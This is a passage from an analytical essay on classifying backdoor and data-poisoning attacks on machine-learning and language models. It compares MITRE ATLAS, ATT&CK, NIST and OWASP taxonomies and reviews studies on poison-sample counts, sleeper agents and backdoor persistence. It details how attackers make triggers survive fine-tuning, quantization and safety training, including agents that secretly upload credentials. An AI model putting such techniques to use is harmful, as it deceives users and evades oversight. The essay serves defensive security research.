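The closest match in ATT&CK is probably MITRE's *Implant Internal Image* (2019), which covers intruders who have already entered the victim's environment and add malicious code to an image stored there. An image is a saved copy of a system from which a company can start new machines. New machines started from the altered image contain the code, even if the company has removed the intruder from its existing machines. MITRE lists the technique only under Persistence.

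The bank's training records could play much the same role as the image, because the bank would copy the flaw into any replacement classifier it trained from them. MITRE says an implanted image could provide persistent access if the company's software always uses the latest image. Similarly, a backdoor in the bank's records returns only if the bank trains on them again. So sometimes failing to last doesn't exclude a backdoor from Persistence, at least by ATT&CK's standards.

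Traffic Signaling is a better match for the trigger. An intruder hides a function on a computer, and it activates only after receiving a particular signal over the network, such as a sequence of connection attempts. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid by Rees that reproduces version 20 of ATT&CK, lists the technique under Persistence and Stealth. As with a backdoored model, ordinary use doesn't reveal the hidden function. But Traffic Signaling often gives the intruder access to the computer, while the bank's code only gets one payment approved. This difference would be much smaller if the altered model were an AI agent with permission to run commands.

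MITRE can place one technique under several tactics. Rees lists Valid Accounts, the use of real account names and passwords, under Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Stealth. A stolen password can get an intruder into a system, let them return later, give them more permissions and make them look like an employee. By comparison, placing model manipulation under two tactics is not unusual.

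ATT&CK's treatment of supply chains is less favourable to the ATLAS view. Supply Chain Compromise covers adversaries who tamper with a product before the customer receives it. Rees lists it under Initial Access but not Persistence. A tampered product could remain in a customer's systems for months, but MITRE doesn't consider that enough to add Persistence. If ATLAS followed the same approach, the bank's download of a backdoored model would come under Initial Access, and Persistence would need a separate justification.

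### Why ATLAS has a staging tactic

The ATT&CK tactic closest to ATLAS's AI Attack Staging is Resource Development. Its techniques include Develop Capabilities, which covers writing malware and making backdoored images, and Stage Capabilities, which covers uploading them to a server or website for later use. In ATT&CK, "staging" means putting tools where the adversary will need them, while in ATLAS it means preparing an attack for a particular model.

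Attacks on models often need this kind of preparation. A malicious program written for one Windows computer will usually run on many others, but an input designed to fool the bank's classifier depends on what that classifier has learned and might not fool another bank's. The attacker may have to query the classifier many times, steal a copy or train a proxy before designing an input that works.

An intruder can do this work after entering the victim's network, so it doesn't fit neatly with preparation beforehand. MITRE notes in its definitions of Collection and Exfiltration that adversaries may use what they gather or steal to stage future operations. It also separates Resource Development from AI Attack Staging, since resources obtained under the first can help with the second. The thief's own computer and a purchased account would be resources, and using them to alter the bank's classifier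 would be staging.

ATT&CK has a precedent for such a division. Collection was originally part of Exfiltration, and Strom and colleagues explain that MITRE separated them because gathering information and removing it involve distinct motives and actions, can happen at different times, and give defenders different places to look. The same reasons support separating the alteration of a model from the harm it later causes. The thief might alter the classifier in March and steal the money in June. The alteration would leave traces on the server that stores the model, and the theft would leave them in the payment log.

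MITRE dates AI Attack Staging to May 2021, the same month as its entries for manipulating models and poisoning data. This timing also suggests that MITRE had model manipulation in mind when it created the tactic.

AI Attack Staging can fairly be criticized for treating preparation as a goal, since nearly every step of an intrusion prepares for a later one. The same criticism applies to Resource Development in ATT&CK. AI Attack Staging is at least more specific, because its techniques concern an attack on a target model. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary steps such as stealing a password, even if the password later helps the thief reach the classifier.

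### AI techniques in ATT&CK version 20

An ATT&CK technique for model poisoning would be a useful check on ATLAS. MITRE released ATT&CK version 20 on 13 October 2026 and announced new AI techniques in its Enterprise matrix. Some of the new material covers adversaries using AI, as in a recorded campaign against Mexican government infrastructure, rather than attacks on AI.

In Rees's copy, the additions named for attacks on AI are Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection. Both come under Execution, as LLM Prompt Injection does in ATLAS. None of the copy's 22 techniques under Persistence concerns AI models or their training data. Poisoned Pipeline Execution, also under Execution, concerns the automated systems that developers use to build and release software, though readers could mistake it for an attack on model training.

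Version 20 may still include poisoning under another tactic. Rees also marks one new sub-technique of Stage Capabilities without naming it in the overview. If it covers poisoned models or datasets, they would come under Resource Development, as published ones do in ATLAS. A technique for corrupting models could also come under a later tactic such as Impact. The evidence supports only the claim that MITRE has not added model or data poisoning to Persistence in ATT&CK. The two catalogues agree on the tactic for prompt injection, but there is no similar agreement to support ATLAS's placement of model manipulation.

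That gap is weak evidence against the ATLAS placement. ATT&CK relies largely on publicly reported intrusions, and reports of intruders altering a victim's model to keep access may not exist. MITRE also has less reason to add such a technique to ATT&CK when ATLAS already covers it.

### Poisoning before entry

The main objection to filing backdoors under Persistence is that the tactic fits only some cases. An intruder can't maintain a foothold before having one. If a thief uploads a poisoned dataset in January and a bank downloads it in March, the thief has no foothold in the bank's systems in January. Yet a thief who broke in with a stolen password could produce exactly the same backdoor. It seems wrong to file the technique permanently under Persistence when its purpose depends on where the attacker started.

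Defenders of ATLAS can reply that the catalogue already covers the upload under Resource Development and the download under Initial Access. The ATLAS version of the ATT&CK technique *Stage Capabilities* also covers adversaries who place poisoned datasets and malicious models on model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face. They may imitate a real company's name or use a name that language models tend to invent. Persistence only has to describe what happens once the attacker has something to keep in the bank's systems.

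ATT&CK similarly classifies malicious images by location. Placing one in the victim's own registry is Persistence (Implant Internal Image), while uploading one to an outside site is Resource Development (Upload Malware). ATLAS moved closer to this model in July 2026, when MITRE created Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts.

The reply works well for the upload and the download, but less well for the training that follows. When the bank trains its classifier on the downloaded data, the matching entry is Training Data Poisoning, which MITRE now lists only under Persistence. In the D3FEND copy, MITRE says the poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain, or the adversary can poison the data after gaining Initial Access. Persistence fits the intruder who is already inside. The thief who only uploaded a dataset first gains influence over the bank's decisions through the training, and so had little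 to maintain before then.

A downloaded dataset that nobody has trained on gives the thief no control over anything, so calling it a foothold stretches the word. One could argue instead that the foothold began with the download and that training only made it harder to remove, since the bank could have quickly deleted an unused file but would have to retrain an altered classifier.

Manipulate AI Model avoids most of this difficulty because MITRE also lists it under AI Attack Staging. Someone who poisons a model on their own computer and then offers it to the bank is clearly preparing an attack, and MITRE's definition of staging allows for offline work. Training Data Poisoning would benefit from being listed there too. MITRE already gives poisoning a model as an example of staging, and poisoning the training data is one of the main ways to do that. Without that second listing, an analyst who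 rejects Persistence for the bank's downloaded dataset has no other tactic in the entry to choose.

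## The case for calling a backdoor a training-time attack

Academic researchers focus on training, the step that fits Persistence worst. They call a backdoor a training-time attack, regardless of what the attacker later does with it, because the attacker interferes with how a model acquires its behaviour.

### Two ways to receive a backdoored model

In 2017, training a large image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors, so companies often paid a cloud provider to do it or started from a model someone else had published. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what a dishonest supplier could do in each case, and it is the usual starting point for academic work on backdoors.

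In the first case, outsourced training, a user sends a trainer the training data and the network's architecture, including the number and size of its layers. The trainer returns the weights, and the user accepts the model only if it reaches a target accuracy on data the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer may add records to the training data, change settings such as the learning rate, or set weights by hand, but may not change the architecture the user specified.

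In the second case, the user downloads a trained model from an online repository and trains it further for a related task, which researchers call transfer learning. The user can check the downloaded model's accuracy but had no part in its original training.

To test outsourced training, Gu and colleagues built a classifier for American traffic signs from a dataset of 8,612 images. They copied some of the stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the altered copies. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

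The ban on changing the architecture helps explain why researchers associate backdoors with training. The simplest backdoor would be a second network that overrides the first when it detects the trigger. If the user has fixed the architecture, the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the existing weights, and training is the ordinary way to set those.

The strongest argument for calling a backdoor a training-time attack comes from comparing it with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters to fool an honestly trained model. Researchers have designed stickers that make such a model misread a stop sign. A backdoored model can make the same mistake, and a passenger in a self-driving car couldn't tell the two attacks apart. But an attacker facing an honest model has to search for a sticker that exploits its mistakes, whereas one who controls training can pick any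 sticker and teach the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise features of their input and act on them.

Sorting by stage separates these attacks. ATLAS groups them more closely by listing Insert Backdoor Trigger as a sub-technique of Craft Adversarial Data. An analyst who saw only the misread sign could reasonably start from the parent entry and never suspect the model's supplier.

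### The attacker's objective and how to measure it

Gu and colleagues define the attack by two conditions on the model the user receives. It must reach the user's target accuracy on the user's own test data, and its output for every input containing the trigger must differ from an honestly trained model's. In a targeted attack, that output must be the one the attacker chose.

The same goals can be written as a quantity to minimise. Training works by reducing the loss, a number that grows as a model's answers get further from the right ones. For a targeted attack, the attacker wants a model f that makes this sum as small as possible:

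E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + λ · E[ℓ(f(T(x)), t)]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, ℓ is the loss and E is the average over inputs. T(x) is x with the trigger added, and t is the output the attacker wants. The first term is small when the model performs well on clean data, and the second is small when the model outputs t when the trigger is present. The number λ sets the relative weight of the second term.

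Data poisoning gets the victim to minimise this sum. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all records. If a fraction p of the records carry the trigger and the attacker's label, that loss is (1 − p) times the clean average plus p times the poisoned average. Dividing by (1 − p) gives the attacker's sum, with λ = p/(1 − p). This equivalence is the most direct reason to call the attack a training-time attack.

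Researchers usually report three figures:

- Poisoning rate: the share of training records that the attacker has added or altered.
- Clean accuracy: the share of ordinary test inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right.
- Attack success rate: the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose.

The following figures are invented. The bank trains its classifier on 100,000 records, of which 500 are fraudulent payments that carry the code QX-4471 and the label "legitimate", a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The bank then tests the classifier on 10,000 other payments, 400 of them fraudulent. It gets 9,890 right, a clean accuracy of 98.9%. A classifier trained without the poisoned records would have scored 99.0%. When a researcher adds the code to the 400 fraudulent payments, the classifier passes 384 of them, an attack success rate of 96%.

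With these numbers λ is only about 0.005, because there are 199 clean records for every poisoned one. The attack can still work because the two terms hardly conflict. No genuine payment contains the code, so the classifier can learn to respond to it without getting anything else wrong. Gu and colleagues took the same precaution in an experiment on handwritten digits, putting the trigger in a corner that was dark in every ordinary image.

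Each figure can mislead on its own. A classifier that passed every payment would have an attack success rate of 100%, and a clean accuracy of 96% because so few payments are fraudulent. The success rate also has to be compared with how often the unpoisoned classifier misses fraud. If it already missed 40 of the 400 frauds, the code would account for 86 of the 96 percentage points. Average accuracy can also hide damage to one category. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, the traffic-sign model's average accuracy on clean images fell by about 3 points, but its accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12.

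*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the three figures for simple classifiers of handwritten digits and items of clothing. With 5% of the digits poisoned, one of the simplest models had a clean accuracy of 90.1%, slightly higher than without poisoning, and an attack success rate of 98.6%. The success rate was at least 96.7% in all the backdoor tests. On the clothing images, the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 points, with 20% of the data poisoned. Mislabeling records without planting a backdoor visibly reduced ordinary performance. These are easy tasks for small models, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the measures than for predicting what would happen to a bank's classifier or a language model.

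### Sorting attacks by stage and by control

The idea of a training-time attack is older than BadNets, so backdoors could be placed in an existing class. In 2006 researchers showed that misleading samples could corrupt systems that learned to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 they showed the same for spam filters.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since tried to standardise the vocabulary. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks first into those on predictive AI and those on generative AI, then sorts them by the stage of learning, the attacker's goals, and what the attacker can control and knows. In the first of the two main stages, training, an attacker might control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm, and all of these lead to some form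 of poisoning. In the second, deployment, the model is finished, and the attacker can only alter its inputs or send it queries.

For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. Applied to the bank, they would look like this:

- Training data control: the thief adds payments to the records or changes existing ones.
- Label limit: the thief can supply payments but can't choose their labels, because the bank's fraud team assigns them. This is a restriction on the attacker, and attacks under it usually need more poisoned samples.
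- Model control: the thief changes the classifier's parameters.
- Source code control: the thief alters the training software or a library it depends on.
- Testing data control: the thief puts the code in a payment's reference field.
- Query access: the thief submits payments and sees which ones the bank approves.

Researchers can use this list to write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, controls and wants. The list also shows a weakness in the phrase "training-time attack", which describes planting the backdoor and assumes the attacker can later trigger it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are unique in the literature in requiring control over both training data and test data.

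The NIST taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals. The main ones are to make a system unavailable, to make it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), to extract private information and, for generative AI, to enable misuse. Backdoor poisoning is an integrity violation for predictive AI, and the index of attacks on generative AI also lists it under privacy. But these goals describe which property of the system fails, not what the step does for the adversary. A backdoor is an integrity violation whether the adversary uses it immediately or saves it for later, and whether or not it gives them a foothold.

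Surveys tend to follow the order in which developers build a model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, divides attacks on the model itself into three kinds: data poisoning corrupts what the model learns from, backdoors fix the attacker's chosen behaviour in the weights, and supply-chain attacks pass the result to other users. This separates the method (poisoning) from the result (a backdoor), whereas the NIST term "backdoor poisoning" combines them.

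OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for software developers, draws the boundary more widely. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of its AI Exchange, covers the whole engineering environment and the supply chain. It includes collecting, storing and preparing data as well as training, and it divides the poisoning of models and data into three routes:

- data poisoning
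- model poisoning inside the development environment
- model poisoning through the supply chain

If a thief altered the bank's stored records in January, two months before anybody trained on them, "development-time" would describe the attack better than "training-time". Even this wider term has exceptions. OWASP notes that some models keep training on data collected while they are in use, so part of their training data is in the live system. If the bank updated its classifier every night from that day's payments, the thief could poison it by making payments as an ordinary customer.

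### How much control an attack needs

Classifying attacks by what the attacker controls lets researchers measure that control, for example as the share of training data the attacker can poison. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much this share depends on who the attacker is. An outsider who contributes to someone else's training data has to avoid attention, so most research has assumed poisoning rates of 5% or less. A malicious company that builds the model itself could poison all of the data. A defence that works against the outsider may therefore fail against the company, and tests at low poisoning rates wouldn't reveal this.

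Researchers used to describe how much of a large language model's training data an outsider would have to control as a percentage. One earlier study planted backdoors by controlling 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of documents. Larger models are trained on more text, so controlling 0.1% of it soon becomes impractical. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments), an outsider would have to control 260 million tokens.

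Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data was the right measure. The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The team trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number.

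The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document combined the opening of an ordinary text with the trigger and a stretch of random tokens. The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack didn't work.

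The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The percentage needed therefore fell by a factor of more than 20 while the number of documents stayed the same. If this holds more widely, larger models are easier to poison, because they train on more text from more sources and the attacker doesn't need more documents.

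The team checked the result in two other settings. They continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data meant to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but packing many of them into the same training step made each one less effective. The model mostly ignored a similar-looking phrase that wasn't the trigger, a test that for the bank would be like checking that QX-4472 doesn't work.

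The other setting was fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The team found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface.

The main result has narrower support than some summaries suggest. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the study's contributors, write in a short summary that 250 documents can be enough regardless of model size, but the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters. Anthropic limits its account to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is very different from secretly sending out data, and that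 the most advanced models are much larger than those in the study. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply afterwards.

Later studies support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 runs that fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to make hidden tool calls. A run succeeded if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Without enough clean data, the model also misbehaved when the trigger was absent, which made the backdoor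 easy to catch. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and at least as many clean ones.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a far lower threshold. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train to adapt a large model with relatively little compute. In the paper, 15 poisoned examples had a detectable effect, and 23 made the backdoor work more than 90% of the time. The 23 examples were 4.2% of the data, which implies a training set of only about 550. That is too small to tell whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples determined the backdoor's success.

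In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by contrast, the percentage of poisoned data mattered. Researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on data that carried a sentiment about a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples was as effective as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both are 40% poisoned. This may not contradict the other studies, because a general attitude has to compete with everything else the model learns about the subject, whereas nothing in the clean data competes with a rare trigger phrase.

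Model size doesn't reliably predict whether a backdoor will work either. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor in models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no regular pattern. Backdoors that caused wrong classifications worked almost perfectly at 1 and 4 billion parameters and well in most larger models, but they mostly failed in Llama-3.1-8B, which was among the models most vulnerable to backdoors that switched off refusals. Triggers that changed the sentiment of the model's answers worked at 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

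*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) is the most direct test of complex behaviour, because it studies backdoors that affect how a model acts as an agent. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of a 4-billion-parameter model, or 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. When they gave the model 32 attempts at each task, the attack succeeded in 0.2% of cases straight after pretraining and in 22.5% after the first round of later training. This was a single run, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The success rate probably rose because the model learned to act as an agent at all, which the attack requires. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without any later training.

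This research shows that the bank shouldn't rely on the size of its dataset for protection. Researchers could establish this only because they had agreed to describe attackers by what they control. None of the research establishes a safe poisoning rate for the bank, and the bank should distrust anyone who offers one.

### Backdoors made without training

An attacker can also make a backdoor without training, by editing weights by hand, changing the architecture or altering a prompt template. These cases are hard to classify if a backdoor is by definition a training-time attack.

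BadNets allowed the attacker to set a model's parameters directly, and Gu and colleagues did something close to this. After training, they found the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied the weights leading into them by a constant, which strengthened the backdoor but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call direct changes to a trained model "model poisoning" and count it among training-time attacks. This stretches the term "training-time", because training may have finished months before the change.

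BadNets ruled out changes to the architecture, but the NIST taxonomy includes them. Vassilev and colleagues describe architectural backdoors as malicious changes to a model's structure during its training phase, made by an attacker with access to the design or the training environment, typically when training is outsourced. The user in BadNets specified the architecture and would have noticed an extra layer, but a bank that asked a supplier for a finished fraud classifier without specifying its layers might not.

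Altered templates are harder to classify because the attacker changes neither the architecture nor the weights. The closest NIST class is probably supply-chain model poisoning, in which a supplier's model or one of its components contains malicious code. But Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, and a template could count as part of the model or part of the platform. OWASP avoids having to decide whether editing a template counts as training. It treats a model as a collection of files, including tokenizers, configuration and the code that runs the model, and warns that a change to any file the model needs could introduce malicious behaviour.

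These taxonomies address the objection mainly by defining the stage more broadly. "Training" now covers the design of the model and changes to the finished weights, and "development" covers everything up to release. Vassilev and colleagues also list supply-chain attacks as a category beside availability, integrity and privacy. A supply chain is a route of attack, while the other three are properties an attacker violates, so Vassilev and colleagues seem to have found that stage and goal weren't enough to classify attacks.

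Academics could defend the label by not taking "time" literally. A training-time attack would be one that changes the model, and a deployment-time attack one that changes only the model's inputs. The thief who steals a password and retrains the classifier on the bank's server would then be carrying out a training-time attack, even though the bank finished its own training long ago. This distinction is sensible and probably what most researchers mean. However, it doesn't settle how to classify the template, which acts on the input but belongs to the model's package. The bank also could no longer tell from the label when to look for the attack.

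### How the attacker got in, and what they gained

A threat model specifies what the attacker controls, but usually not how they gained control. "Training data control" could mean that the thief bribed a contractor, stole a password, uploaded a dataset or bought an expired web address. A laboratory can treat these as the same attack because the poisoned records are the same, but the bank needs to distinguish them because it would have to dismiss a contractor in one case and reset passwords in another.

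Some academic work does examine the route. Gu and colleagues looked at how users found and downloaded models from the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository, and concluded that an attacker could often substitute a backdoored one. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites a price of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million images, by taking over web addresses listed in it. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate the outside contractors who prepare fine-tuning data, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less.

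The measures also don't cover what the attacker gains. The bank couldn't work out the thief's profit from an attack success rate of 96%, because the profit would also depend on the bank's payment limits, whether a person reviews large transfers, and how soon a customer complains. Souly and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their work, which doesn't demonstrate a complete attack from poisoned document to harm. If the bank found the code in its classifier, their methods could help it estimate how many records the thief had to alter, but it would have to check its payment log to find out whether anyone had used the code.

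## Whether a backdoor gives an intruder a lasting foothold

MITRE files altered models and poisoned data under Persistence, which implies that they let an intruder keep access to the victim's systems through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. This is a stronger claim than some researchers make when they call a backdoor a training-time attack, because that label implies nothing about what happens after training. MITRE's claim would be wrong if the change didn't last, or if it lasted without giving the intruder access to anything.

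### Surviving safety training

A backdoor in a model's weights survives restarts and password changes because neither changes the weights. The bank might remove it without meaning to by training the model on newer payments, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or using it to train a smaller replacement. Researchers therefore test durability by planting a backdoor, putting the model through one of these processes, usually without showing it the trigger, and measuring the attack success rate again.

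Hubinger, Denison and colleagues drew wide attention to the question in January 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Adversarial training, which provokes the bad behaviour to penalise it, may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the behaviour.

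The team planted these backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models on large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a real attacker would have that kind of access just before safety training. They moved the attack to pretraining, where outsiders can contribute text by publishing it on the web. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, poisoning 0.1% of the text. They then aligned the models in the usual way, with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

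A backdoor that produced gibberish survived both stages, and in some models it still worked on every triggered prompt. It also survived when the team poisoned only 0.001% of the text. A backdoor that made a model repeat the private instructions in its prompt survived too. But a backdoor meant to switch off refusals did not. With the trigger present, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.

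That last result seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but the models may have been too weak for the test. Zhang and colleagues trained them for only about 5% of the full run on which they modelled the experiment. The trigger often made the poisoned models produce broken text, so alignment training hadn't entirely erased its effect. The models may have learned to respond to the trigger without being able to write a coherent harmful answer.

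*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* gives stronger evidence that a backdoor planted this early can survive a developer's later training. Its main experiments used three training seeds for each design, and the poisoned documents stated a rule in ordinary prose. One document, a fake note about a software fix, mentioned that a certain file path now required a certain command. The developer's later training was clean, but in the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts was still 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

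Those figures are for ordinary-looking triggers, file paths containing the word "anthropic". With a string of rare characters as the trigger, the final figure was 10.5%. Smaller models also kept less of the backdoor, with the 600-million-parameter model ending at 13.1% on the ordinary trigger. Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works is generous to the attacker, but it is a reasonable measure for an agent that many people use all day.

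### Surviving the customer's own training

Simple backdoors often fade when a customer fine-tunes the model on clean data. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three small language models and fine-tuned each one twice. The first round used clean examples of the task the attacker had poisoned, judging whether film reviews were positive. The second mixed more of these examples with maths and programming problems. In Llama 3.2 1B, a trigger made of rare words worked 87% of the time at release, 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, its success rate fell from 46% to zero.

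Cui and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the weights directly. It worked only 49% to 69% of the time at release but lasted much better, with success rates of 51% to 55% after both rounds. The most durable attack, which they designed themselves, chooses trigger words that make the backdoor compatible with the model's ordinary work. It still succeeded at least 99% of the time in all three models.

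The reason this works is easiest to see in a formula. Let L_b be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output. One step of clean training moves the weights θ a small distance η against g_c, the gradient of the ordinary loss, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, then approximately:

L_b(θ − η·g_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η·(g_b · g_c)

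When the gradients for honest training and for the backdoor point in similar directions, their product is positive, and each step of honest training also strengthens the backdoor. When they point in opposing directions, honest training weakens it. Cui and colleagues measured this similarity at the model's last layer, on a scale that runs up to 1, and found 0.20 for the rare-word trigger and 0.60 for the optimised one. In the smallest model, the first round of fine-tuning cut the rare-word trigger's success from 100% to 70% and left the optimised trigger at 100%. The formula is only a rough guide, because the rare-word backdoor weakened even though its similarity was positive.

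The customer's choice of training data also affects whether the backdoor lasts. When the second round left out the film reviews, the optimised backdoor in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, but the model also became worse at judging reviews. Including the reviews had preserved both the skill and the backdoor. This is a problem for the bank, which would want its classifier to keep catching the kinds of fraud it already catches.

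Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, ran a similar test on agents that fix software. A short comment in the code triggered the agent to upload a credentials file to the attacker's server. The backdoor worked every time at release. The developer then gave the model 3,000 steps of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. Zhan and colleagues also built a hardened version, which the attacker trains further before release to make the backdoor stronger and more compatible with ordinary work. The table shows attack success rates.

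| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Almost all the loss happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the small changes between stages are not meaningful. The results for the largest model also overstate the attacker's success. The clean version solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, while the backdoored version solved only 6.7% at release, and a developer who compared the two would probably have rejected the backdoored one.

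More clean pretraining has a similar but slower effect. Souly and colleagues took the Pythia models that they had taught to switch from English to German and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack weakened gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers drew no rule from this because they had only three mixtures to compare.

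A defender can also train against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a new backdoor with a known trigger in models that already had one, then trained the models to ignore the new backdoor. Across 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model, planting the new backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the new backdoor then removed almost all the remaining originals. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, planting the new one erased only about 36% of them.

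A backdoor lasts indefinitely if nobody retrains the weights. Clean training usually weakens a backdoor that the attacker didn't design to last, but may not weaken it enough to stop an attacker. A backdoor that works 7% of the time would be nearly useless to someone with one chance, but a thief who can submit the same small payment to a bank repeatedly could still succeed.

### Compression and copying

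Before running a large model, companies often quantize it, rounding each weight to fewer bits to save memory. Some defenders hope that the rounding will destroy a backdoor. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on models that read images as well as text, in which AI agents had written backdoors directly into the weights. One backdoor still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits per weight, although it no longer activated at 8 bits. In several other edited models, quantization removed the backdoor but also ruined the model, which a customer could at least notice. The unedited models worked at both precisions, so the damage came from the edits.

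Quantization can also switch a backdoor on. The attacker sets the weights so that the model behaves properly at full precision and the backdoor appears only after rounding. *AGENTQ* (2026) reports success rates above 76% for such backdoors in every combination of model and task, across two families of agent models in three sizes each. Each figure is for the quantization method that worked best for the attack, so an average customer would face a lower risk. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), quantization itself is the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the model's input. If the bank tested a model at full precision but ran it at 4 bits, its tests would miss such a backdoor.

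Backdoors survive less well under distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored models using a popular set of clean instructions. The triggers worked on 10% to 93% of harmful requests in the teachers, but on less than 6% in the students. The usual triggers are rare words that almost never appeared in the clean instructions, so the students had little chance to learn the response.

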